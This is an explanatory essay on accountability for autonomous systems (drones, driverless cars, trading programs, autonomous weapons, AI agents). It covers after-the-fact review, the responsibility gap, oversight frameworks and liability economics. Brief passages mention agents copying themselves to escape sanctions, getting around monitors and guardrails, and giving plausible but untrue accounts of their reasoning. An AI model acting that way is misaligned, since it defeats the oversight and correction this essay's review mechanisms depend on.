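# After-the-fact review and supervision as ways of holding autonomous systems to account

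## What accountability is and why it needs review after the fact

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, automated trading programs, some drones and weapons, and AI agents that write code or run errands online for their users. Because no one approves each action, people often learn what such a system did only afterward. Holding anyone to account for its conduct therefore depends heavily on examining what has already happened, which is called after-the-fact or ex-post review.

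A delivery drone, for example, might follow a route planned by its software across a hospital helipad that the aviation authority has closed to drones. Even if no helicopter is near and the parcel arrives on time, somebody owes an explanation. The obvious candidate is the delivery company that runs the drone, though the firm that wrote the route planner may know more about the cause. The company might have to explain itself to the aviation authority or the hospital, or to a court if the outcome were worse. The explanation might lead to a fine, a corrected map, or nothing.

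### The definition and its three stages

Writers on AI accountability often use a definition from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper on the European Union, Mark Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the drone case, the delivery company is the actor, and it must account for the drone to the aviation authority, which is the forum.

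On this view, giving an account has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the two discuss the information, and the forum judges the actor, imposing consequences if it sees fit. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same test to AI and finds that in too many cases people cannot question it or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it.

If any one stage is missing, the drone case is no longer a case of accountability. If the company only publishes its complete flight logs, anyone can see that the drone was over the helipad at 14:02, but nobody can make the company say whether its map was out of date or whether the planner chose to cross the closed zone to save battery. Bovens makes the same point about freedom of information in government. Openness can give a forum the information it needs, but it does not by itself lead any particular forum to scrutinize what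 happened.

Or suppose the authority spots the trespass on radar and fines the company the same day, without asking anything. The company may well deserve the fine, but the authority does not know what fault it has punished, and the company can pay without fixing it. Or suppose the company answers every question frankly, then flies the same route the next morning because the authority has no power to act.

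Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens requires that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because that possibility distinguishes being answerable from providing information as a courtesy. He prefers the word "consequences" so that the definition includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but often secure redress. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a graded version by Fox, in which an institution that only gives access to existing information has "opaque" transparency. If outsiders can also demand explanations, the institution has clear transparency and a soft form of accountability. Hard accountability requires the power to sanction or compensate.

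The definition also covers only conduct that has already happened. If the delivery company consults residents before it launches the service, that is consultation rather than accountability, because there is no conduct yet to justify. A software barrier that keeps drones out of closed zones isn't accountability either, because it controls the drones without requiring anyone to explain their conduct. Bovens accordingly treats accountability as one form of control among several. The distinction between review and control beforehand is less sharp in practice, because an actor who expects a later review will often behave differently now.

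### Virtue, responsibility, blame and liability

The word "accountability" has many other uses. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, divides uses of the word into two main groups. In the first, accountability is a virtue, and calling a company or an official "accountable" means that they are open, fair and responsive. In the second, it is a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account afterwards.

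The virtue is easy to invoke but hard to test, because people disagree about what accountable behaviour consists of and the standards vary with the role and the period. Bovens reports a survey of bills put before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, between 50 and 70 of them had "accountability" in the title, and most hardly used the word again. The mechanism, which includes after-the-fact review, is easier to check for. It exists if some body can demand an explanation from the delivery company and act on it. This doesn't depend on how conscientious the company is, since a conscientious company may have no forum to face and a careless one may have a very strict regulator.

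Responsibility is broader than accountability. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel divides it into forward-looking and backward-looking kinds. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something is the case, such as an employee's duty to keep the drone's map of closed zones up to date. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability all concern something that has already happened, and each requires something different.

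Whoever is accountable for the helipad flight owes an explanation of it, and that explanation may be a good one. Blame requires more. On van de Poel's analysis, the person must have been capable of acting responsibly, must have a causal link to the outcome through an act or omission, and must have done something wrong. A reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing shifts the burden onto the person to give an account, but it doesn't prove that they are to blame. Liability concerns who bears the legal cost, and a law can make the company pay for a broken roof tile even if no one there made a mistake. Causing an outcome doesn't by itself make someone accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow the example of someone who leaves an empty seat on a bus, so that two strangers sit together and later marry. That person helped bring about the marriage but doesn't owe anyone an account of it.

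The distinction between accountability and blame matters especially for autonomous systems, because some of the best-known arguments that nobody can be held accountable for them are actually about blame.

### The forums

Bovens distinguishes at least five types of forum. His own examples are public bodies facing parliaments, courts and auditors. The cases on the right below illustrate how the types apply to autonomous systems.

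| Type | Who sits as the forum | An autonomous system as the matter at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, with voters, parties and the media around them | A parliament questions the defence minister about an autonomous weapon that the army used |
| Legal | Courts | A cyclist sues the operator of a driverless car that hit her |
| Administrative | Inspectors, auditors, ombudsmen, supervisory authorities | A financial supervisor asks a bank why its trading program flooded a market with orders |
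| Professional | Peers who enforce a code of practice | A medical tribunal asks a doctor why she relied on a diagnostic program |
| Social | Interest groups, customers, other stakeholders | Residents demand that a delivery company explain its drone flights over their street |

Political accountability follows a chain of delegation in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. It fits a private delivery company imperfectly because the company is outside this chain. A parliament would usually scrutinize the company indirectly, by questioning the minister whose agency issued the permit.

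The forums also differ in what they can compel. A court can force the company to appear. An ombudsman usually cannot, but reports to a parliament or minister who can apply pressure. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. Residents mostly depend on the company's goodwill, and he leaves open whether groups like theirs are full accountability mechanisms yet, since they often lack any means of judging and sanctioning. One flight can come before several of these bodies, each with its own criteria, so the company may satisfy the aviation inspector and still lose in court.

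Bovens finds three purposes of accountability recurring in the literature. Accountability lets citizens control those who act on their behalf, checks concentrations of power, and makes organisations learn. It can also give victims a hearing after a disaster. Cranefield and Oren consider learning important for software agents, but think concentrated power is probably less of a concern there than in human society. They may be right about agents dealing with one another, but the concern looks as serious as ever where a handful of companies run the agents. Learning is especially valuable in this field because the same route planner may be flying thousands of drones, so a good explanation of one incident can lead to a correction for all of them.

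### Why an account has to be open to checking

The case for mechanisms to oversee, discuss and verify conduct starts from the actor's interests. The delivery company wants to keep its permit, so it would rather tell the authority "our map was a day old" than "our planner crosses closed zones when the battery runs low." If the authority cannot find out which is true, an honest company and a dishonest one can give the same account and will receive the same verdict. The verdict then no longer depends on the conduct it was meant to judge. Accountability therefore requires verification, based on evidence that does not rest on the company's word, chiefly records of what the drone sensed and did.

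Evidence alone is seldom enough to judge an incident. A position trace can show that the drone was over the helipad but not why, and some reasons would excuse it, such as swerving to avoid a crane. The authority therefore has to question the company and follow up on its answers, and the company needs the chance to point to circumstances it did not control. The discussion stage allows for both, so it protects the actor as much as it serves the forum.

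The authority also needs a norm to judge the conduct against, meaning a rule about conduct that gives practical content to a value such as the safety of patients. The fact that a drone flew over a hospital shows a failing only if the flight broke a norm. The norm has to exist before the flight. If the authority makes it up afterwards, it can condemn or acquit whomever it likes, and the actor had no way of complying. Bovens calls legal accountability the most unambiguous type because courts apply detailed standards that statutes and precedents have already laid down.

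One tradition of accountability does not depend on norms agreed beforehand. Cranefield and Oren follow two historians, Day and Klein, in tracing accountability to two ancient roots. One is the audit, in which an official of a Greek city or an Egyptian kingdom checked a steward's books against clear rules. The other is the Athenian assembly, where office-holders had to justify themselves ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, or face a trial that could end in exile or death. The assembly wanted a persuasive account, and its members might well disagree about what made a policy right. Much political accountability still works this way, and it would be odd to deny that it is accountability. But persuasion works tolerably well only when the judges can form their own view of the conduct. They mostly cannot do so for a learning route planner, or a weapon acting far from any witness, so the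 audit is the better model for such systems. Norms set beforehand can still change, because forums revise them while applying them. The authority may excuse this flight and write a stricter rule for the next one.

Accountability also requires someone with the authority to demand the records, summon the company, and order changes. Without a standing overseer, people can question the actor only when it agrees to listen.

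These steps apply whether or not a system is autonomous, but autonomy makes them harder to do without. A company can ask a human pilot why they strayed over a helipad, but when the route planner does it, nobody at the company made the decision or watched it happen, so the company must investigate before it can explain anything. Live control may not be a substitute for this review. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that humans can no longer intervene once someone has launched an autonomous weapon, and argues that a broader framework of oversight that includes institutions must therefore replace the demand for human control. Organisations also have to prepare early to give an account later. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that when organisations let AI systems act on their behalf,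 liability that is absent from the controls and the evidence beforehand arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

### The accountability gap

Suppose now that the company opens all its records, and they show that the route planner, which learns from its own flights, found over some weeks that flying across the helipad saves battery. No employee chose that route, and the programmers could not have predicted it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot handle cases like this.

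Matthias bases his argument on control. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not. The manufacturer gives the operator control through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A householder is responsible if a candle in normal use burns down the house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine disrupts this division because it changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker might be able to prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but still be unable to predict that particular incident. Society can give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

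Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and considers who could be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and in any case a system that learns will make choices they could not foresee. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But if the machine really picks its own targets, the officer would be punished for decisions he did not control. The machine cannot stand trial either, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us, and no foreseeable weapon could suffer that way. Just war requires that someone be answerable for the deaths, so Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons would be unethical.

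He compares them to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to bear responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses the same case to argue the opposite, on the grounds that when a child soldier kills civilians, most people would blame the officer who handed over the gun and few would blame the child.

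The disagreement is over whether responsibility requires control over an action as it unfolds, or only over the decision to start it. The main example in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and hits a cyclist. The driver has no control at the moment of impact, but we still hold them responsible because they knew what kind of accident could happen and freely chose to run the risk. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, or the user of a self-driving car, is responsible for accidents of a foreseeable kind even if nobody could foresee the particular one. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility may remain where the consequences really were unforeseeable.

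Review after the fact seems to me more than enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, though it would fall short if we expected it to identify a culprit for every harm.

The delivery company chose to fly with a route planner that learns. It can explain that choice, the limits it set and the checks it ran, even if no one at the company is to blame for the route.

Forums already work this way with human organisations, where so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes how courts and inspectors often turn to the organisation as a whole and need not settle which official met which criterion for responsibility. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the lift's maker might answer for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Schulzke argues against Sparrow, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that the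 military chain of command offers a way to determine who is responsible.

US courts seem to be moving in the same direction. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds that they are converging, through different legal doctrines and without a federal statute, on the view that AI companies bear meaningful responsibility for what their systems express and do.

Part of the gap remains even so. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) places the debate between "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be resolved, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb it, and notes that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have split the gap into four. This division helps because a company that answers to a regulator partly closes the gap in public accountability, while the gap in culpability, the absence of anyone who deserves blame, may stay open. Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer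 unfairly concerns the culpability gap, which a fine on an organisation does not close.

### Software agents as givers of accounts

In all of this, people or organisations give an account of the system. Cranefield and Oren propose that software agents take part themselves, by keeping the information they may later need, answering questions about their conduct, and demanding accounts from other agents.

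Their example is a fictional earthquake relief operation. A ground robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, while the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rule allows a request only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator cuts the threshold to one hour and orders more frequent mapping, which means postponing the drones' maintenance. A few days later, several mapping drones fail because of the missed maintenance, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician. The robot's answer was useful because it identified the rule that needed changing, while the supervisor's review traced the later failure to the operator.

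The standard objection is that a system cannot bear consequences, and so cannot complete the third stage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that an AI lacks the personhood, intent or capacity that legal responsibility requires. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that it is pointless to blame something that cannot feel blame, though it does not rule out that machines might one day be different.

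*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that an agent may not need to be able to suffer to be held accountable. An agent with property has something to lose, so a forum could require it to hold capital or insurance against the damage it might do, or make it pay for computing power from an account and shut down when the money runs out. The weakness, according to the paper, is that an agent under sanction might copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm close it and open another.

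For now, agents can plausibly help with information and discussion, but consequences have to fall on the people and organisations behind them. The forum also has to check an agent's explanation of its own conduct, as it would any other assertion. In 2018, a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons stated in a guiding principle, which Verdiesen quotes, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

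## Choosing between prior approval, live supervision and later review

A forum can check an autonomous system before anyone uses it, while it runs, or after it has acted. In the helipad case, the aviation authority could have refused a permit until the route planner passed a test with closed zones on the map. It could have followed the flights on a screen and ordered the drone to turn back, or it could have waited and asked for the logs. Prior approval can prevent harm, but it relies on predictions about what the system will do. Live supervision deals with what the system is doing, provided somebody is watching. Later review has the most evidence but comes too late to prevent the harm under review. Most systems need some of each, so in practice a forum has to decide how much it can safely leave until afterwards.

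### Nine places to put a check

Verdiesen developed the Comprehensive Human Oversight framework for weapons with the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. It is a useful map of the options and has three layers: the weapon itself (technical), the people who operate it (socio-technical) and the institutions above them (governance). Each layer is divided into the periods before, during and after use, which gives nine blocks. Each cell below describes what a block requires, then names the instrument used for that purpose in Dutch military operations.

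| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions set limits and settle who answers to whom: a UN or NATO mission mandate | An institution oversees the operation: the military's targeting process | A forum demands an account and can impose sanctions: an evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Operators set limits on use, knowing what the weapon can do: rules of engagement | Operators follow the weapon's behaviour and can step in: a forward air controller | Operators examine what happened and account for it: an after-action report |
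| Technical | The weapon receives the right settings: its control status | A feedback mechanism compares results with the goal: a missile's guidance | People can verify and understand the result: a battle damage assessment |

The blocks depend on one another. The mandate sets out a mission's tasks but does not cover the use of particular weapons. Commanders base the rules of engagement on it, and those rules limit the settings operators may give the weapon. After a strike, the damage assessment goes into the after-action report, which the military police pass to the public prosecutor and which should also inform the evaluation for parliament. The government publishes that evaluation online, including the number of times its forces used weapons. It sometimes orders a second review five years later, but is not obliged to. Lessons from these reviews often fail to reach the next mandate, because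 the Netherlands conducts the reviews and the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

When the three researchers applied the framework to autonomous weapons, they found two gaps, both in the middle column. In the operators' block, people set the weapon's goal but the weapon selects the means, so by design no operator controls the particular steps it takes. In the governance block, no independent institution oversees the weapon during use. The Dutch military's targeting process is methodical, with six phases from the commander's intent to an assessment of the results, but nobody outside the military monitors it.

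No independent body monitors ordinary air strikes either, so the governance gap is older than autonomous weapons, but autonomy makes it more serious. With no pilot to question, investigators may have only the machine's records, and no outsider who can confirm that what the after-action report describes happened. The lack of independent monitoring during use therefore also weakens later review, and anyone who plans to rely on that review has to arrange for trustworthy evidence while the system is running.

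The researchers considered three remedies: independent monitoring, a new way for operators to control the weapon, or a mechanism inside the weapon that keeps it to its goal. They left the choice open. Verdiesen's thesis also links the framework to the Glass Box method, which turns values into norms that an observer can check.

### Why "oversight" and not "meaningful human control"

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 brought to prominence from 2013. Verdiesen prefers "oversight" for three reasons. Engineers and soldiers usually take "control" to mean direct power over outcomes, which nobody has after launch. Other fields use the word differently, so two governments can endorse meaningful human control and want different things. The literature has also not produced a consistent version of the concept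 that a military could apply.

Some versions require very little. The requirements of an early and much-cited one would be equally sensible for a rifle: operators must decide consciously and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, the weapon must be well tested, and its users must be well trained.

Santoni de Sio had co-written a more demanding version. It requires that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and that someone can trace the system's actions to at least one person who properly understands them. It doesn't require direct control of each action, which brings it close to oversight. It still leaves out an institution that can demand an account. That seems a real omission, because a commander may understand a weapon well and never have to explain its use to anyone.

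Changing the word does not solve the practical problem, though. Verdiesen acknowledges complaints that existing oversight is ineffective and may erode until it is meaningless. A parliament that receives a report but asks no questions has a formal oversight role but does not exercise it.

### Harm that cannot be undone, and systems that act too fast

The framework helps locate checks but gives little guidance on how heavily to rely on each. One test is whether anyone can undo the harm. If an AI agent makes a bad edit to a document with a version history, a colleague can restore the old text, so a review next week is early enough. But a review held after a weapon destroys a house is too late to undo the damage.

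Many actions look more reversible than they are. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) traces typical actions by coding, office and customer-service agents from the user's permission to repair. A programmer can restore a repository from a snapshot but can't recall the notification the agent sent to customers. A mistaken change to a shopping cart is easy to reverse, but a nonrefundable airline ticket bought by mistake may call for compensation. Agents commonly handle errors by retrying the task, which doesn't undo an email sent to the wrong person and could make things worse.

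Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend concentrating human attention just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, and also where uncertainty is high or the action affects someone other than the user. A request for approval that appears after a payment has gone through is useless as a safeguard, even if it leaves a record of consent.

Some systems act too fast for later review to prevent much harm. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second will send 600,000 in ten minutes, possibly before a reviewer has looked at any of them. A person watching live is not much better off, because the program will have sent thousands more orders by the time they understand the first bad one. Large numbers of similar systems add to the danger. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that agents from different firms may converge on the same strategy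 without any collusion, because developers trained them on overlapping data. The agents could then herd faster than human traders would. Engineers have to build limits into such systems beforehand, such as a cap on orders or an automatic cut-off.

Prior approval works best when testers can reproduce the conditions of use. Driverless cars are a reasonable candidate, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for principles that aim to make them at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. General-purpose AI agents are harder to approve in advance because they work out their own methods for reaching a user's goal, perhaps recruiting other agents, and their behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to show before release that they conform to its rules, but Reed and colleagues argue that it specifies the required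 processes in too much detail. An inspector can confirm that a developer carried out a test without learning whether it was the right test, and risks that legislators did not foresee in 2024 can escape the strictest duties.

### Liability compared with regulation

If prior checks were free and accurate, a forum could use them for everything. Because they are neither, it has to compare them with the alternatives. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling accident risks. Under liability, injurers pay for harm after they cause it. Under regulation, an authority sets safety requirements beforehand. He identified four considerations that bear on the choice:

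- Whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk. A party usually knows its own activity better than an official does, which favours liability, since someone who expects to pay for harm has a reason to use that knowledge.
- Whether the party could pay in full for the harm. If it could not, it has less to fear from a lawsuit, which favours regulation.
- Whether the party might escape being sued at all, for instance because victims cannot tell who hurt them. This also favours regulation.
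- What each method costs to administer. Courts deal only with the cases in which something went wrong, but inspectors have to visit the careful along with the careless. This tends to favour liability.

Shavell thought existing practice broadly followed this logic. The law leaves ordinary accidents mostly to liability and directly regulates serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that neither method produces the right amount of care by itself, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers can escape paying. Using both is generally better.

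Autonomous systems weaken the argument from knowledge. The developer of an AI model knows its limitations and a bank in Frankfurt knows how it will use the model, but commercial confidentiality often keeps them from telling each other, as Reed and colleagues describe. If the law makes only the bank pay for harm, the financial incentive to prevent it falls on a company that cannot see much of the risk. This suggests that some rules set in advance should require firms to share information along the supply chain. Regulators should not simply take over, since they may know less than either company.

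Prior approval of software also costs less per flight than inspecting thousands of human pilots, because one examination of a route planner covers every drone that uses it. But each update may require a new examination.

Another disadvantage of waiting is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when court decisions are unpredictable, the risk of a lawsuit discourages firms from doing things that would benefit society. They propose that an authority gather some information about risks in advance and use it to set standards. Firms that comply would then pay reduced penalties or, in some situations, none. British regulators already do something similar. Reed and colleagues note that the regulators' enforcement policies state or imply that a firm that followed official guidance may only have to correct the failure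 for the future. But a firm might follow outdated guidance and stop thinking about risks that the guidance omits.

### A worked example of deterrence

An operator's ability to pay interacts with its chance of escaping a penalty. Suppose a trading program will cause losses of 10 million unless its operator takes precautions. If investigators always trace such losses to their source, a penalty of 10 million is enough, because the operator bears the full loss its carelessness causes. If they trace only one case in four, the operator pays 2.5 million on average and has no financial reason to take precautions that cost more.

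The standard answer is a larger penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The right total is the harm divided by the probability of detection:

penalty = 10 million ÷ ¼ = 40 million

An operator that faces a one-in-four chance of paying 40 million expects to pay 10 million, which is the full harm.

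This works only if the operator has 40 million. If its assets are 15 million, a court can order the larger sum but cannot collect it, so the calculation becomes:

expected penalty = ¼ × 15 million = 3.75 million

A precaution that cost 5 million and prevented the loss entirely would leave society 5 million better off. But the operator would have to spend 5 million to avoid an expected penalty of 3.75 million, so it does better by taking the risk. Raising the fine to 100 million makes no difference. Economists, including Shavell (2005) in *Liability for Accidents*, call this the judgment-proof problem.

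If better monitoring raised the detection rate to two cases in three, the appropriate penalty would fall to 15 million, which this operator could only just pay. Alternatively, the law could require operators to hold more assets or buy liability insurance, as it already does for some drivers, banks, construction firms and handlers of hazardous waste. Both requirements, which Shavell examines in a later article, have drawbacks. A minimum level of assets shuts out small firms, even careful ones. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe the operator's precautions and adjust the premium to match. An insurer that understands a trading program no better than the regulator does will charge careful and careless operators much the same.

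Companies can also limit how much they stand to lose. In 1990, as the United States prepared to remove dollar limits on liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced they would cut back shipments there in vessels they owned or managed. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with few assets.

The calculation leaves out some sanctions. Losing a licence can cost a firm more than its present assets, and directors may care about their reputations. It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, when the operator can influence it. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm with minimal monitoring can plausibly deny knowing about a problem, while a firm with thorough monitoring creates evidence against itself. A penalty of 40 million therefore gives an operator more reason to keep poor logs, so large penalties after the fact need to be combined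 with a prior duty to keep records.

### Patrols and alarms

Detection can work in two ways, which McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a study of how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups scrutinize an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy.

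McCubbins and Schwartz argued that patrols were scarce because Congress sensibly preferred alarms, not because it had lost control of the agencies, as earlier political scientists had thought. With alarms, other people do most of the searching, and members spend their time on violations that someone cares about. The theory is incomplete, since Congress also does a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted.

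Alarms suit systems whose mistakes are obvious to the people they affect. A cyclist knows that a driverless car hit her, and residents notice drones over their street. They will report such things at almost no cost to the regulator. But people cannot report mistakes they don't notice. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. Each applicant saw only their own treatment, and recognising discrimination required comparing many cases. Office agents pose a milder version of this problem. A colleague may notice a changed record without knowing that an agent changed it, so Shi and DiFranzo want affected people to receive notice and an identifier for the action.

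Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* used data on 13 million public comments about proposed regulations to show that members of Congress respond selectively to those comments. A regulator that relies on complaints may also hear mostly from people with the time and confidence to complain.

Patrols can find violations that nobody has noticed, as well as near misses, which rarely produce complaints because nobody was hurt. They also give the operator a reason to behave well in every run, since any run might be sampled. A reviewer who reads one run in twenty at random has a 5% chance of catching a single bad action, but about a 92% chance of catching at least one instance of a failing that occurs in fifty runs. Patrols are therefore much better at finding repeated failings than one-off disasters, for which the regulator needs an alarm or a check beforehand.

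### The objection that later review comes too late

Reed and colleagues doubt that retrospective supervision can manage the risks of autonomous AI at all. Regulators now rely mainly on information that firms supply after the event, and one of their aims is to find patterns of failure that a whole industry can guard against. An agent's behaviour is hard to reproduce, so one breach is weak evidence of whether the same service will commit another. The agent's explanation of its own reasoning may also be plausible but untrue.

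Reed and colleagues propose supervision in which reviewers have real-time access to logs and test results, clear ways to raise an alarm, and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They think this is workable only with automation. The Mills Review, a 2026 review of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, has recommended that the regulator develop AI agents for such supervision.

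Under live supervision, a user who approves every step gives up most of the benefit of having an agent. Frequent requests for approval also tire people, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that users get used to them and consent without much thought. Shi and DiFranzo would therefore place a few checkpoints at the dangerous moments and let the agent run without interruption the rest of the time.

Automated supervisors do not get tired, but somebody has to check them too. A supervisor that uses the same model and evidence as the agent may miss the same things. Reed and colleagues themselves point out that training may give agents an incentive to get around monitoring and guardrails. A regulator has to examine a sample of a supervisor's work to find out whether it missed violations or halted harmless work, and that is a form of later review.

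There is also some evidence that the public knows more about how agents keep logs than about how anyone would stop them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or records, but only 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed and 4 described a clearly independent checker. Just 2 clearly described how to repair an action's effects outside the system, and 1 described how an affected person could challenge an action. One main coder classified the documents. Companies may also have controls that they do not publish, so these figures measure what outsiders can see and cannot be used to estimate how many agents run without such controls.

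The objection is convincing about preventing harm, especially from fast systems, but much less convincing about accountability. If a supervisor stops an agent from emptying a customer's account, somebody still has to find out why the agent tried and whether the bank should have given it access. Reed and colleagues accept that regulators need to analyse failures after the event to judge a firm's plans to prevent a recurrence.

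The table applies the tests to six kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Example | Main check | Work left for later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, low stakes | An agent edits a document with a version history | Patrols that read a sample of runs | Finding repeated mistakes |
| Hard to undo, slow enough for a person | An agent buys a nonrefundable ticket | A person's approval just before the purchase | Checking that the request for approval was clear and timely |
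| Hard to undo, too fast for a person | A program trades in a volatile market | Prior testing, with automatic limits during use | Explaining why the limits held or failed |
| Grave, and unstoppable after launch | A military launches an autonomous weapon | Prior approval of the weapon and the mission, with independent monitoring | Investigating the harm and who must answer for it |
| Harmful in ways that victims cannot see | A scoring program flags benefit applicants | Prior testing and regular patrols | Comparing outcomes across many cases |
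| Visible to victims, with an operator who can pay | A delivery drone breaks a roof tile | Complaints and liability | Establishing the cause and the compensation |

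## Turning values and norms into criteria a reviewer can check

A reviewer checking whether a driverless car changed lanes safely can look up its speed, its position and the distance to the car behind, but none of these figures measures safety. One reviewer might call the manoeuvre unsafe because the driver behind had to brake, while another might call it safe because nobody got hurt. Respect for civilians raises the same difficulty in an air strike. Unless someone has settled what these values require in the situation, reviewers judge the conduct by their own ideas of safety or respect, which the operator could not have known beforehand.

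A criterion states a norm precisely enough that evidence can show whether the conduct met it. Van de Poel, whose account Verdiesen draws on, describes a hierarchy with a value at the top, norms below it and specific requirements at the bottom. People write requirements by working down from the value, which takes good knowledge of the field, and question a requirement by working up to find the reason behind it. A norm has to be both an appropriate response to the value and a sufficient one. Obeying the speed limit is an appropriate response to the value of safety, but it isn't sufficient, because a car well under the limit can still cut in dangerously.

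### From safety to metres and seconds

UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) describes traffic scenes in terms that a computer can check, and takes its thresholds for lane changes from this regulation.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | The safety of other road users |
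| Norm | A car that changes lane must leave an approaching car enough room to slow down without braking hard |
| Criterion | The approaching car needs to slow by no more than 3.0 m/s², and the gap never falls below the distance that the lane-changing car travels in 1.0 second |

Suppose a car moves out at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 metres ahead of a car approaching at 35 m/s (126 km/h). The gap must not fall below 25 metres, so the approaching driver has the other 25 metres in which to lose 10 m/s. If the driver takes half a second to react, the cars draw 5 metres closer before any braking starts, and 20 metres remain:

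required deceleration = 10² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s²

The lane change passes. But if the driver takes a full second to react, only 15 metres remain:

required deceleration = 10² ÷ (2 × 15) = 3.3 m/s²

Now it fails, although the car did exactly the same thing. The verdict depends on the reaction time assumed for human drivers, so a usable criterion has to set that time as well as the deceleration limit. The regulation's own limit applies only under specified assessment conditions.

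Choosing that reaction time partly means deciding how much risk to impose on slower drivers. Kroes and van de Poel, whom Verdiesen cites, conclude that nobody can measure a value objectively, because each step towards a measurement requires another value judgement. They advise designers to base their choices on existing technical standards, definitions in law and moral philosophy, and experience with earlier designs. Standards can be out of date, and the right threshold varies with the setting. A safe distance for a military drone over empty country may be far too small for 300 drones in formation above a football stadium.

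Even with good thresholds, one criterion may not be enough. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) assesses lane changes in live traffic in three ways, because their safety "may not always be straightforward to evaluate". It compares the distance at the start of each manoeuvre with a critical distance from UN rules, simulates an attentive human driver to estimate how difficult the manoeuvre was for the car behind, and looks at how hard that car's driver actually braked. These assessments can give conflicting results. For example, if the driver behind is unusually alert, a lane change that started much too close may end with only gentle braking.

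### The Glass Box method

In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) proposed a general two-stage procedure for setting and checking such criteria. The "glass box" is a transparent set of rules around a system whose own workings may be opaque.

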